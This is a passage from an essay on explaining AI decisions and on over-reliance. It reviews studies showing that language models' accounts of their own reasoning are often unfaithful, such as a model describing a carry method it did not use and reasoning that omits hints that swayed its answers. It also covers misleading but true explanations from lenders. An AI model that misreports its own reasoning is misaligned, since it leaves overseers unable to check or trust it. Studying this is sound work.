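People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its answer even though it is wrong. Several early experiments found that explanations did not prevent this. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this is because people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. Over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced it when they made the AI's answer to a hard maze easier to check.

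This supports Harding and colleagues' decision to rate a message lower the more effort it takes to understand. But their listener always takes in the message, however much effort it requires. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a real listener may skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's answer anyway.

In *Selective Explanations* (2023), Lai and colleagues tried to make explanations easier to use by showing only the part of a model's reasoning that fitted the recipient's preferences. In their first study, participants said what they considered relevant, either by criticising the model's explanations or in an open-ended way. In the second, the preferences came from a panel of similar users. The selective explanations showed promise in reducing over-reliance and improving joint decisions. However, Lai and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to participants being able to give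 their own input, which may have made them think harder about the task regardless of what they were then shown.

Selection of this kind could also hide what a developer most needs to see. If someone filtered the explanation of the "tennis racket" photograph by what people consider relevant, they would probably remove the player's shorts first. The shorter explanation would then make the classifier seem more sensible than it was.

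### Language models' explanations of themselves

Language models make this problem worse because they can produce a fluent explanation of anything, including their own answers. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes using this ability for "Explanatory AI", which would help people understand a subject without necessarily revealing how the system reached its output. Such a tool is fine as long as nobody mistakes an explanation of the subject for an explanation of the system.

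A model's explanation of its own behavior can help one listener and mislead another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model's reply described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That reply would help a child who wanted to learn addition, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sums the model was likely to get wrong.

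In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team, Yanda Chen and colleagues, measured how often models' written reasoning left out something that had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness.

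The hint passes the but-for test, since the model gave another answer without it. In most cases, the written reasoning therefore left out an actual cause. The steps the models did write down may still have affected their answers. Using a hint takes little work, but a model may have to write out more of what it is doing when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps. Newer models have replaced both models, so the percentages may no longer apply.

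Nyrup and Robinson admit that, under their listener-relative theory, an explanation that satisfies people but is unfaithful could in principle be good. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and his relatives believe in astrology. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about his illness, an astrological explanation may be a good one. But Nyrup and Robinson argue that this is rarely the only purpose, and that giving relatives nothing but a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They prefer to argue about that openly as an ethical question instead of settling it by defining "explanation".

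Harding and colleagues reply more directly that the cited cause must be real. The stars did not cause the prediction, and carrying the one did not cause the answer 95, so neither can be a true explanation of the output, even if it pleases the listener. This requirement is a good reason to prefer their theory when explaining AI models.

However, the requirement protects people less than it seems to, because the listener usually can't check whether the cause is real. Suppose the lender falsely tells our applicant that her debt alone decided the outcome. She pays it off and gets the loan, so her reward is as high as if she had heard the truth. The mistake matters only later, if she is in debt again but has a better income. She will then expect a refusal and won't apply, although the model would approve her. A score based on one decision doesn't include this later harm.

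A true explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose a lender's model refuses people only if they have a low income and live outside certain postcodes. A regulator knows that income matters and thinks there is a 50% chance that postcodes do too. Investigating is worth 1 if postcodes matter and −1 if they don't, and not investigating is worth 0. Without an explanation, he investigates half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. The lender then tells him that it refused an applicant "because of her income".

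The low income was a real cause, so the explanation is true. A literal regulator learns nothing from it and still gets 0.5. But a pragmatic regulator who assumes that the lender wants to help him will infer, as Bob did at the late meeting, that the lender would have mentioned postcodes if they had mattered. He therefore leaves the lender alone and gets 0. The theory's most sophisticated listener does worst here because the lender does not share his aims.

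The regulator could avoid this mistake by running the model again with only the applicant's postcode changed. He would need access to the model, and lenders often have commercial reasons to refuse access.
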